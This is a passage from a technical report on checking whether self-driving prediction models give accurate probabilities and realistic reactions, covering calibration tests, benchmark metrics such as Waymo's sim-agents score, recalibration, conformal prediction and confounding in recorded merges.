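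With 20 drivers in 1,000, the true rate is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%, which is enough to reject 0.4%. Confirming a true rate of 0.4% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take far more data, about 15,000 independent approaches.

### Forecasts of acceleration and position

The standard check for acceleration, which has no yes-or-no outcome to count, is the *probability integral transform* (PIT). It records where in the forecast distribution each real value fell. If a model predicts braking of 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the model gave only a 2.3% chance to braking that hard or harder, so the PIT value is 0.023.

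If the distributions are right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends mean the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. For safety, the values at the hard-braking end should also be counted separately. If 5% of the values lie below 0.01, drivers brake harder than the model's one-in-a-hundred level five times as often as the model predicts.

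An even spread is necessary but not sufficient. A model that ignored the scene and gave every driver the same distribution of accelerations, copied from ordinary traffic, would produce an even spread but couldn't distinguish a driver who is about to brake from one who isn't. A separate count for drivers who are closing on the car ahead would reveal this failure.

Positions on the road have two dimensions, and many predictors describe them with a two-dimensional normal distribution. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, use a check for this case that resembles the PIT. They take the distance d between the predicted and the real position, measured in standard deviations in each direction. If the forecast is right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance of a value no larger than d² is

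1 − exp(−d²/2)

Suppose a forecast has a standard deviation of 1 metre along a pedestrian's path and 0.3 metres across it. The pedestrian ends up 2 metres past the forecast's mean position and 0.3 metres to the side of it, so d² is 4 + 1 = 5 and the pedestrian is on the edge of the 92% region. Over many pedestrians, 8% should end up outside that region.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that training on the logarithmic score can produce badly calibrated predictors. Reducing the error in the average predicted position may be easier than learning how uncertain the prediction should be, so a network may end up with regions that are far too small or too large. This doesn't contradict the algebra above. The true probabilities score best on average over unlimited data, but a flexible network trained on a small sample can fit that sample closely and then give the same narrow regions in new traffic.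 They instead train the network to match the chi-squared distribution directly. They report more reliable confidence levels on two sets of pedestrian recordings, and better planning by a simulated robot that moved among the recorded pedestrians. Neither set is a record of cars, and the pedestrians followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the robot.

### What benchmark scores leave out

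Prediction benchmarks mostly measure how close the predicted paths come to the real one, rather than whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. A predictor typically outputs six possible paths for a road user, with a probability for each. The most common score, the *best-of-six displacement error*, is the distance between the real path and the closest of the six, either averaged along the path or measured at its end. The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which none of the six ends within a set distance, such as 2 metres, of the real path's end.

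Neither score uses the probabilities. If the approaching driver doesn't slow, and one of the six predicted paths shows this, the predictor gets the same score whether it gave that path a probability of 0.4% or 40%.

*Mean average precision*, a main score in Waymo's challenges, uses the predicted probabilities only to rank predicted paths. It measures how far correct paths rank ahead of incorrect ones. Squaring every probability would leave the score unchanged, even though a 0.4% chance would become 0.0016%.

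Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mode-as-Sequence* a predictor that took first place in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge. They write that the confidences it assigns to paths need not sum to 1, because their relative ranking is enough for uses such as motion planning. A ranking is enough for a planner that considers only the most likely paths, but a planner that weighs 5 seconds against 1,000q needs the value of q, which a ranking doesn't supply.

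They also explain why confidences are hard to learn. The usual training method rewards only the predicted path nearest to the one recorded. When two paths are nearly the same, small differences determine which one gets the reward, so their individual confidences mean little. Their own predictor generates paths in sequence, basing each on the earlier ones, which reduces duplicates. An engineer testing any predictor can avoid part of the problem by adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same consequence, such as those in which the driver doesn't slow, and checking the total.

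The Argoverse 2 benchmark comes closest to scoring probabilities. Its Brier-weighted errors add (1 − p)² to the displacement error, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the path closest to the actual one. The added penalty is 0.69 if the predictor gives six paths equal probability, and zero if it gives the closest path a probability of 1.

Despite its name, this penalty is not a proper scoring rule when there are more than two paths, because it omits the part of the Brier score that penalises probability placed on the wrong paths. Suppose three behaviours have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Forecasting these probabilities gives an average penalty of 0.324, while forecasting 67%, 33% and 0% gives 0.300. The forecast with the lowest average penalty gives no probability to the least likely behaviour, which may be the one that leads to a crash.

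The total also mixes metres with probabilities. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) tests recent predictors on almost 25,000 road users in Argoverse 2. One predictor's Brier-weighted average error over six paths was 1.32 overall and 1.51 for buses. Those totals can't show whether its predicted paths or its probabilities were worse for buses.

### Measurements on current and older predictors

The gap in the benchmarks helps explain why few measurements have been published. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write that existing benchmarks and methods usually focus on accuracy in open-loop tests. The benchmarks also tend to test predictors in isolation, with clean tracks as input. As far as Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues know, most leading predictors that use normal distributions come without any check of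 their confidence levels.

*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), from Uber's self-driving group, is an early exception. The group collected 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix and trained a neural network to predict a few possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds, with a probability for each path. They then grouped the paths by predicted probability and counted how often the paths in each group were the closest of the predictions to what the road user actually did. With three paths per road user, the predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

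That result has two limits. First, about 95% of the test cases were road users going roughly straight, so the plot could look the same even if the probabilities were poor at turns. Second, a path counted as correct if it was nearer than the other two to the path actually taken, however far off it was. The probabilities therefore described only which path would be nearest, not where the vehicle would be. For right turns, even the best of the likely paths ended an average of 5.2 metres from the vehicle's actual position after six seconds.

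*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, to forecast whether a driver would change lanes in the next four seconds. It compared two ways of linking what a car can observe to the driver's intention: *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, and a *Gaussian mixture*, which combines several normal distributions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.056 for gradient boosting and 0.093 for the mixture. Correcting the probabilities using separate data reduced the errors to 0.022 and 0.036.

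The average error was low, but when the uncorrected gradient-boosting model gave a lane change a probability of 20–40%, drivers changed lanes considerably more often than that.

The test set was also small and unlike real traffic. Each evaluation used about 480 moments, split equally between staying in lane, moving left and moving right, and the researchers averaged the results over three such samples. With so few cases, even a perfect forecaster would show some error. In a bin of 48 forecasts at 50%, the observed frequency would typically differ from 50% by about six percentage points through chance.

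The artificial mix of test moments matters more. Lane changes followed two thirds of them (odds of 2 to 1). Suppose they follow only 3% of moments on a real motorway (odds of about 1 to 32). If lane-changing drivers otherwise look the same in the test set and on the road, a correct 50% forecast in the test set corresponds to about 1.5% on the road. Engineers can make this correction when they know both rates, but the published errors don't show how well the corrected probabilities would fit.

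Kılınç and colleagues also cite a 2026 predictor by Özkan and colleagues, whose ECE fell from 0.043 to 0.038 after a simpler correction.

The most detailed check of a planner's own risk estimates comes from simulation. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that predicts several paths for each nearby road user, with probabilities, and uses them to test candidate paths for the ego vehicle. For each road user, the system adds the probability that the detection was false to the probabilities of all paths that stay clear of the ego vehicle. It multiplies these sums across road users to get the probability that the candidate is safe.

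The team tested these numbers in two simulated towns that it had kept out of training. With only the ego vehicle's own detections, the ECE of the path probabilities was 0.013, which looks excellent. The predicted collision risks were less accurate, with an average error of 0.074 across 15 constant-speed test paths in each of 5,962 frames. Of the test paths that the system assigned zero risk, 7.1% hit another road user.

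Detections from roadside sensors and other vehicles reduced that share to 2–3%. It was still 1.8% when the road users' true future paths replaced the predictions, which suggests that missing or misplaced detections caused part of the problem. A predictor can give well-calibrated probabilities for every road user it knows about and still omit an important one that was not detected.

At higher risks, the predictions were instead too high. With the roadside detections included, collisions occurred in 24% of cases with a predicted risk of 35%, and in 57% of cases with a predicted risk of 75%. The system rejects a candidate when its predicted risk exceeds 30%, which corresponded to a real risk of about 20%, so the error makes the system more cautious near this threshold.

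| Forecast | Test data | Calibration error | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change within 4 seconds, gradient boosting (Kılınç and colleagues) | About 480 highD moments, balanced | 0.056 | 0.022 |
| The same, Gaussian mixture | The same | 0.093 | 0.036 |
| Which predicted path a road user will take (Li and colleagues) | Two simulated towns | 0.013 | None tried |
| Collision risk of a candidate path | The same | 0.074 | None tried |

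Every error in the table is far larger than the 0.00016 in the worked example. None of the figures shows whether a probability of 0.4% is accurate.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's probabilities are off in a consistent way, an engineer can adjust them without retraining the model. This *recalibration* needs recordings separate from both the training and the test data.

*Temperature scaling* uses a single number. A neural network produces a raw score z for each outcome and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T:

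p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The engineer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on the calibration set. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which makes the model less confident. The ranking of outcomes by probability within each forecast stays the same.

A single value of T can't correct every part of the probability range. In a model with two outcomes, a T of about 1.42 raises a forecast of 0.4% to 2%, but it also raises a forecast of 20% to 27%, which is a new error if 20% was right. Engineers normally choose T based on the average score, so the few forecasts near the planner's threshold have little influence on the choice.

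*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency among similar forecasts, but never gives a higher forecast a lower result. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts each at 0.2%, 0.4% and 1% that a driver won't slow, and 3, 20 and 12 of those drivers don't. The second group's frequency (2%) is higher than the third's (1.2%), so the method merges the two groups and gives both 1.6%. The first group gets 0.3%.

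This method did best of the three in the lane-change study. It also did best for a simulated racing car in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which predicts from camera images whether a controlled vehicle will stay safe. Before correction, the predictors in that paper commonly gave probabilities that were too extreme, with low ones too low and high ones too high, so they tended to underestimate small chances of danger.

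Isotonic regression depends heavily on how much data there is at low predicted probabilities. If the lowest group contains no driver who failed to slow, its corrected probability is zero, and the planner will enter the gap no matter how severe a collision would be. An engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum probability, for instance the highest value consistent with the data.

A third method in the lane-change study, *Venn–ABERS prediction*, has a guarantee for a limited amount of data, which the other two lack. It fits the isotonic curve twice for each new case, once as if the event had happened and once as if it hadn't, and gives the two results as a range. The theory guarantees that these ranges are compatible with the true frequencies if the cases are independent and come from the same source. Kılınç and colleagues point out that successive frames of a recording aren't independent,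 so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their data. The ranges averaged about three percentage points, far too wide to show whether a probability is above or below 0.5%.

All these corrections assume that the relation between forecast and frequency stays the same. In a new city, or in rain, events forecast at 2% may occur at a different rate, and the correction may even make the forecast worse. Researchers have studied this more in image recognition. Ray and Srivastava (2026) note in *VOLTA*, reviewing earlier work, that calibration there can get much worse when the test images differ from the training images.

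### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a region that should contain the real outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. It works with any predictor, even a poor one. For example, an engineer takes 999 predictions of position three seconds ahead from a calibration set, measures each one's distance from the real position, and sorts these errors. The 950th smallest, say 2.4 metres, becomes the radius of a circle around every new prediction. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the 999, meaning that it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them, the circle contains the real position with at least 95% probability.

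This holds because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it is no larger than the radius in 950 of them.

The guarantee covers the average over all cases. If 95% of cases are straight driving and the circles contain 97% of those positions, overall coverage is 95% even if the circles contain only 57% of positions in the remaining cases, such as merges and turns. Using a separate radius for merges fixes this for merges, as long as enough of them have been recorded. Coverage of 99.6% requires at least 249 recorded merges, and with exactly 249, the radius is the largest error among them.

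A change in traffic removes the guarantee, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If drivers in the rain take longer to stop, 2.4 metres may cover 85% of positions instead of 95%, and the method would not detect the drop. The ego vehicle can also cause such a change, if people drive differently around it than they did in the recordings. Some versions of the method widen the circle after each miss and shrink it after each success. This can restore average coverage in the long run, but only after the misses have happened.

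Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also object that conformal prediction uses data that could have gone to training and doesn't improve the forecast. In its basic form, it draws the same size circle around an erratic driver as around a steady one. It also produces a region, whereas the gap example requires a probability. A region is better suited to a planner that must avoid every plausible position than to one that weighs delay against collision risk.

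The same idea can bound the calibration error itself. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, conformal bounds at the 95% level contained more than 95% of the measured calibration errors. An engineer could use such a bound to state how wrong the probabilities might be, again provided the traffic stays the same.

### Beliefs about hidden driver types

A POMDP planner's probabilities come partly from its belief about each driver's type, and no recording contains a driver's politeness or desired time gap. The engineer can only test what the belief implies about visible behaviour. Suppose the planner gives a driver a 90% chance of being polite and a 10% chance of being impolite. If polite drivers fail to slow 0.1% of the time and impolite ones 3% of the time, the overall probability is

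0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0039

The engineer can then check forecasts of 0.39% against what drivers did, in the same way as any others.

Some hidden states can be checked against later data. Kılınç and colleagues define a driver's intention by whether a lane change follows within the next few seconds, so later frames of the recording show which intention was correct. Their model keeps a belief over three intentions and updates it with every frame. The calibration errors above therefore directly measure how well a belief is calibrated, and they are the closest published test for the driver types in a POMDP.

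Their model also illustrates a common cause of overconfidence. It assumes that frames are independent given the driver's intention, which the researchers accept is only approximately true. Suppose one frame multiplies the odds of a lane change by 1.5. Ten such frames cover 0.4 seconds in highD. Treated as independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability of a lane change from 50% to 98%. If the ten frames are nearly identical, the correct probability is closer to 60%.

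Later events don't directly reveal a driver's personality, and a correct forecast doesn't prove that the model's driver types are right. A model with only one type of driver, who fails to slow 0.39% of the time, would give the same first forecast as the mixture of polite and impolite drivers. If a driver fails to slow at the first encounter, the mixture then gives a 77% chance that this driver is impolite and a 2.3% chance of another failure at the second encounter, while the single-type model still gives 0.39%.

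Telling them apart therefore takes repeated observations of the same person. SHRP 2, which followed volunteers for months, could provide such observations for the volunteers' own driving. In highD, where the typical vehicle is in view for less than 14 seconds, an engineer can at least infer the driver's type from the first half of a track and use it to forecast the second half. If the inferred type doesn't improve the logarithmic score over a forecast for the average driver, the belief about type contains no useful information.

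The planner's assumed mix of drivers can also be tested by averaging its updated beliefs over many drivers. If the mix and the models of driver behavior are right, that average must match the starting mix. If the planner starts by assuming that a third of drivers are timid, but its average belief in "timid" is 60% after ten seconds of observation, then either the starting mix or the model of how timid drivers behave is wrong for that road.

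Errors in the updating procedure are easier to isolate. The engineer simulates drivers of known types using the planner's own model, runs the particle filter on them, and checks whether its beliefs are calibrated. Of the drivers to whom the filter assigns an 80% chance of being aggressive, 80% should be aggressive. A failure suggests a problem in the filter, such as too few particles. A pass shows only that the filter works for drivers who behave like the model.

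Steady predictions are a poor substitute for these checks. In the lane-change study, adding the filter made the most likely intention change between frames about a third less often, at similar accuracy. That helps a planner avoid starting and abandoning manoeuvres. But a filter can also be steady because it responds slowly to new evidence, and such a filter keeps treating a driver as polite for some time after the driver has begun to close the gap.

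## How can the model's account of how others react to the car be checked?

A planner chooses between actions, so its transition model has to predict what an approaching driver will do if the car merges, if it creeps forward and if it waits. A recording shows what the driver did after only one of these actions, so an open-loop test can't check the predictions for the others.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) lists "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the problems that earlier surveys of traffic simulation left out. A model has this validity if it correctly predicts how others would respond to an action that nobody took.

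### Why recorded merges mislead

Drivers watch the car behind a gap, merge when it drops back a little, and wait when it closes up. Merging and yielding are therefore correlated in driving logs partly because drivers merge in front of cars that were already willing to yield. Statisticians call that willingness a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action (merging) and the outcome (yielding).

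Suppose the polite and impolite drivers in the gap example are equally common. As in the previous section, polite drivers fail to slow 0.1% of the time and impolite drivers 3% of the time. In 1,000 recorded encounters, people merge ahead of 450 of the 500 polite drivers but only 50 of the 500 impolite ones. Polite drivers therefore make up 90% of the drivers in the recorded merges, the same mix as before, and 0.39% of the drivers in these merges fail to slow.

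A planner that uses this figure values going at 5 − 3.9 = +1.1, so it enters the gap. But if the planner can't tell polite drivers from impolite ones as well as people can, it merges ahead of both kinds equally often. The rate is then

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0155

and going is worth 5 − 15.5 = −10.5.

Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a calibration check would reveal the mistake. In unused recordings, drivers also fail to slow in 0.39% of merges, so the forecast looks perfectly calibrated.

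*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a theoretical paper on models that predict sequences, sets out the difference between observing an action and taking one. The notation do(merge) means that the car merges whatever the other driver is like:

P(fail | merge) = Σ P(type | merge) × P(fail | merge, type)

P(fail | do(merge)) = Σ P(type) × P(fail | merge, type)

The two lines differ only in their weights. The first uses the mix of drivers that people merged ahead of (90% polite), and the second uses the mix on the road (50% polite). The second line is the *back-door adjustment*, which is correct only if the driver's type comes before the merge and influences it. If merging itself made drivers polite, the first line would be correct, and we can't tell from the data alone which applies.

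The adjustment also requires a record of what the merging driver saw. The tracks show a slight drop in speed, but not a wave or a flash of the headlights. The log must also include enough merges ahead of every kind of driver. The 50 merges ahead of impolite drivers would include one or two failures to slow, too few to estimate the rate reliably. If people never merged ahead of such drivers, the log would contain no information about what happens when a self-driving car does.

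### Giving the predictor the car's plan

Most predictors forecast what other road users will do from past movement alone. *INTERACT* (2026), which describes a research planner, gives this as one reason accurate predictors have so far brought only marginal gains in interactive planning. Such forecasts can cause the long waits at busy merges described earlier, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

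An ego-conditioned predictor takes the car's candidate plan as an extra input and gives a separate forecast for each plan. INTERACT adapts SMART, a neural network that generates traffic movement step by step, into such a predictor without retraining it.

*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) requires *causal consistency*, which means that no later part of the plan may affect an earlier part of the forecast. If the ego vehicle will pull out in three seconds, another driver can't respond to that in the first second. A network that takes the whole plan as input can break this rule. In recordings, a driver often slows at second one and the ego vehicle then merges at second three, so the network can learn to predict the slowing from the later merge.

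Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, avoid the problem by simulating the scene in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, the ego vehicle moves along its plan, and the simulation chooses an acceleration and a steering angle for every other car based on what is within 30 metres of that car. The planner could change its plan partway through, although the published tests used fixed paths.

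Step-by-step prediction doesn't remove the confounding. Once the ego vehicle starts to move over, a model fitted to logs predicts the behaviour of the drivers people usually merge in front of, 90% of whom are polite in the example. *Shaking the foundations* describes this error as wrongly treating the model's own action as evidence about the past. A POMDP planner such as Sunberg and Kochenderfer's avoids it by drawing each driver's type from its belief before trying an action, then keeping that type fixed, but it still has to assume how each type responds. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that conditioning a model on an action doesn't identify the response to an action that nobody chose, and that stronger causal claims need explicit assumptions.

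Little evidence shows how much ego-conditioning helps a POMDP planner. *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) added the ego vehicle's plan to a neural network that updates the planner's belief. In simulation, the success rate stayed at 98% and the average reward rose from 46.2 to 46.6. The test could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the simulator replayed Waymo recordings and gave the other cars only basic reactions, such as not running into the back of the ego vehicle.

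### Natural experiments and planned trials

Confounding disappears when something unrelated to the other driver determines whether the car merges. In a *natural experiment*, circumstances determine this, such as roadworks that close a lane. A driver who reaches the closure has much less choice about whom to merge ahead of, so the recorded responses come from a more typical mix of drivers. These responses may still differ from those elsewhere, because people approaching roadworks expect others to merge.

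A fleet operator can deliberately vary how its cars drive. When a planner rates two safe manoeuvres almost equally, it can pick one at random and log the probability of that choice. Average differences in how other drivers then behave are effects of the manoeuvre. This gives little evidence about merges that the planner rates as dangerous, since it never makes them.

In a planned trial, a volunteer drives the approaching car, and the experimenter randomizes when the other car pulls out. A test track allows real vehicles and braking, but the experimenter has to leave a wide safety margin. A driving simulator allows dangerous merges, but volunteers may brake later than they would on a road because they can't be hurt. In the simulator study of automated trucks described earlier, the experimenters also controlled the share of trucks in the traffic.

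Trials work well for measuring ordinary reactions, such as how quickly and how hard people brake, but poorly for measuring rare failures. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of drivers fail to slow needs about 600 independent merges without a failure. Twenty merges with each of 30 volunteers wouldn't be enough, because each person's responses are similar and volunteers expect the next merge after the first few.

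### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

Since trials are expensive, engineers do most of their closed-loop testing in simulation, with other road users that respond to the ego vehicle. The simplest simulators instead replay a recording, with the planner's car in place of the one that made it. As soon as the planner drives differently from the original car, the replayed traffic no longer responds to what the ego vehicle is doing.

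Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users look far more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. If the planner merges two seconds earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed driver behind keeps to the recorded path and may hit the planner's car. Replay can also make drivers look too yielding. A driver who slowed down for the recorded car will slow down in the replay even if the planner's car stays in its lane.

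Montali and colleagues call cars that follow simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, overly accommodating. A planner that counts on others to yield may therefore look too safe among these cars and too dangerous in replay, where other cars don't react to it. Running both tests shows how much the planner's result depends on other cars' reactions, but its actual safety may not fall between the two results.

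### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo set up a public competition in 2023 to encourage work on simulated drivers between these extremes. Each entrant receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation must advance a tenth of a second at a time, and every road user must observe the updated scene at each step. One model must control the self-driving car and a separate model must control everybody else, so that another planner could replace the car's model.

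The ideal score would be the probability that the entrant's model assigned to the recorded future. But entrants submit only samples, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate the probability of one exact future for a whole scene. The organisers therefore reduce each road user's movement to nine measurements and build a histogram of the simulated values for each measurement. The likelihood of the recorded value is the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin. The organisers add 0.1 to the count in every bin so that a recorded value doesn't get a likelihood of zero when no simulated value falls in its bin.

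For a measurement that changes over time, such as speed, the score is the geometric mean of the likelihoods at each moment. If the recorded speed falls in a bin with a likelihood of 0.4 half the time and in one with a likelihood of 0.1 the other half, the score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The histogram doesn't record when each value occurred, so braking a second later than the real driver only slightly lowers a simulated driver's score. For collisions, each of the 32 futures counts once. If a road user didn't collide in the recording but did in two of the futures, the collision score is about 0.93.

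| Group | Measurements | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 1 each |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 1 each |
| Interaction | Collisions | 2 |
| Map | Distance to the road edge | 1 |
| Map | Leaving the road | 2 |

The final score is a weighted average of the nine, with collisions and road departures making up over a third of the weight. In 2023, a model in which road users kept their speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Submitting the true recording 32 times would have scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling. This score is below 1 because even the real driver's speeds are spread over several bins.

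The organisers found that the score rewards variety, as a score for probabilistic simulation should. A predictor called Wayformer scored 11% better with 32 different futures than with 32 copies of its most likely one.

However, the challenge doesn't include the most important test of a planner's transition model, which is how it responds to unusual driving by the self-driving car. Entrants control the car themselves, and the score compares the whole simulated scene with what actually happened, so a model can score well without having to respond to an unusual merge. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with planners that the entrants haven't seen. The rules also exclude road users who weren't visible at the start, so the simulations never include a car emerging from behind a parked van.

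### Recent scores, and what they miss

The challenge has changed since 2023, so scores from different editions aren't comparable. The 2025 edition also counts vehicles that run red lights. Current models score above the old ceiling. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 edition for SUMO, a widely used simulator with a hand-written driver model. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.763 for SMART and 0.765 for CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further on its own simulated drives.

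Models that score better sometimes also drive better. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a driving model from Boston scored 0.679 in simulated Singapore traffic and reached its goal 42% of the time. After practising against copies of itself on Singapore's map, it scored about 0.765 and reached its goal over 90% of the time.

A simulated driver can score higher and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a score of 0.68 for simulated drivers that learned only by driving among copies of themselves, and 0.725 for others whose training also kept them close to human driving. A small version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but it collided more and completed fewer of its drives.

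Wang and colleagues trace some of the abnormal behaviour to gaps in the recordings. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't detect, the log contains the braking but not its cause. A model that learns from many such clips will sometimes brake when there is no obstacle.

Wang and colleagues describe one example in detail. In the recording, a vehicle slows down, probably for something ahead, and disappears from view after about four seconds. CAT-K copies the deceleration and brings the vehicle to a stop in the middle of an empty road. Their own system, CRAFT, keeps it moving. The unexplained stop scores 0.6120 on the challenge's metric, higher than the 0.5103 for the normal driving.

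CRAFT adds a second network that rates each candidate movement before the simulator picks one. This lowered CAT-K's official realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. But it also reduced the share of scenes in which any moving road user collided from 15.7% to 10.8%, and the share with a traffic-light violation (which included stopping at a green light) from 36.5% to 26.6%. The official score misses some of these events because it covers only selected road users with long enough recorded tracks.

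These results show that the score can miss serious faults, but they don't establish that CRAFT's traffic is more humanlike overall. The team trained CRAFT to avoid collisions and traffic-light violations, then judged it partly by counting them. The stopped-vehicle example is also a single case that the team chose.

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) objects to how collisions are scored. Some recorded "collisions" are probably labelling errors, and a simulator loses points for not reproducing them. The paper cites an analysis in which a model that drove exactly like the recorded people, but never collided or left the road, would score 0.72, while one that also matched the recorded frequency of those events would score 0.82. Like CRAFT, the paper's method suppresses collisions, so both teams would benefit if the criticism were accepted. Montali and colleagues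 defend the principle of reproducing collisions on the grounds that real drivers do have close calls and crashes, and a simulator that removes them may make a poor planner look safe.

An engineer can use the metric to reject a traffic model whose speeds or distances are plainly wrong. To validate the modelled reactions, the engineer also needs to count unexplained stops and other abnormal behaviour among all road users, and repeat the count with the planner that will drive the car.

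### How small errors grow

A transition model predicts one step, but a planner applies it dozens of times in a row. Suppose the model overestimates a driver's acceleration by 0.1 m/s². After one 0.75-second step in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulation, the predicted position is off by 3 centimetres, about as much as the measurement error in the highD drone recordings. If the error persists for t seconds, the position is off by

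½ × 0.1 × t²

That is 3.2 metres after eight seconds and 45 metres at the end of a 30-second search.

Not every error grows this way. An IDM driver who ends up too close to the car ahead brakes and returns to the desired gap, which partly corrects the error.

Learned models have a further weakness. A mistake puts the simulated car somewhere that real drivers rarely go, the network has seen few examples of what to do there, and its next prediction is likely to be worse. Engineers call this *covariate shift*. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. If the chance of a first mistake is ε per step, the expected number of wrong steps out of T is then

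Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], summed from t = 1 to T

which is roughly εT²/2 while εT is small. With a 1% chance per step and 40 steps, about seven steps are wrong on average. If each mistake left the later steps unaffected, the figure would be 0.4.

In the 2023 challenge, for example, Wayformer, which had learned from fixed recordings, scored 0.575 when it made a new prediction twice a second and 0.338 when it did so ten times a second. More frequent updates made the model rely more often on its own previous output, although they should also help a driver respond to others.

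The choice of training method can reduce the problem. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared two ways of learning from drone recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merges. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to copy the recorded action in each situation. The alternative lets the network drive in simulation and rewards it for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the recordings. After ten seconds, the typical position errors were similar, at 14.4 and 13.6 metres. But with behaviour cloning, the collision rate was 10.6% and the rate of leaving the road was 5.9%, compared with 0.65% and 0.2% for the alternative.

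One-step accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a model for planning. The engineer has to start the model from many recorded scenes, run it for as long as the planner looks ahead, and compare the simulated gaps and speeds with the recorded ones at several points in each run. Average position error at the end of the run would have missed most of the difference between Konstantinidis and colleagues' two models.

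### Does better prediction lead to better driving?

Two recent studies compare open-loop and closed-loop scores across driving systems. Both use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests rank the systems identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results for eight planners on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models, which interpret images and text.

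| Study | Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* | Overall NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| The same | Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| The same | Collisions | 0.45 |
| *DriveHierarchy* | Recognising what is in the scene | 0.66 |
| The same | Combining it into a picture of the scene | 0.60 |
| The same | Higher-level reasoning | 0.42 |

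The 0.90 correlation is encouraging because the NAVSIM score covers several aspects of driving. According to the same paper, earlier work found no reliable correlation between simple displacement error and closed-loop driving. Eight planners are too few to distinguish the low correlation for collisions from zero or from a strong correlation, though a correlation that low would be worrying for a safety test. It may also be low because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so very cautious planners lose points there that they keep on NAVSIM.

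Neither study isolates the transition model. An engineer can do so by keeping the planner fixed and swapping the predictor, as *Closing the Loop* (2025) does on the nuPlan benchmark.

Huang and colleagues compared four predictors with a POMDP planner in 200 simulated scenes. The planner succeeded in 94% of scenes with the three predictors that had learned only from recordings, and in 98% with the fourth, which updated its belief during the drive. All four had almost the same displacement error, 0.83 to 0.85 metres. However, the fourth predictor's forecasts changed about a third as much from one moment to the next, and it more often gave the highest probability to the path closest to the real one (32% of the time, against 27% for the same team's offline version). The difference in success is about eight scenes, and the fourth predictor had also trained in the simulator used for the test, so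 some of its advantage may come from familiarity with that simulator.

Some prediction errors don't affect driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered the internal predictions of three neural driving models, either to make another vehicle appear to cross the car's path or to correct a wrong prediction. The car's plan stayed the same in 68 of 181 cases (38%).

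## Does the model produce rare dangerous events at the right rate?

Drivers in the IDM and similar car-following models never crash. Suppose a normal IDM driver is travelling at 25 m/s, 10 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would just prevent a collision, but the IDM equation gives about 180 m/s², roughly twenty times what tyres can deliver. The equation does not include reaction delays, lapses of attention or a limit on braking.

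A planner that uses such a model assigns zero probability to a collision between two cars ahead or to a driver behind failing to stop.

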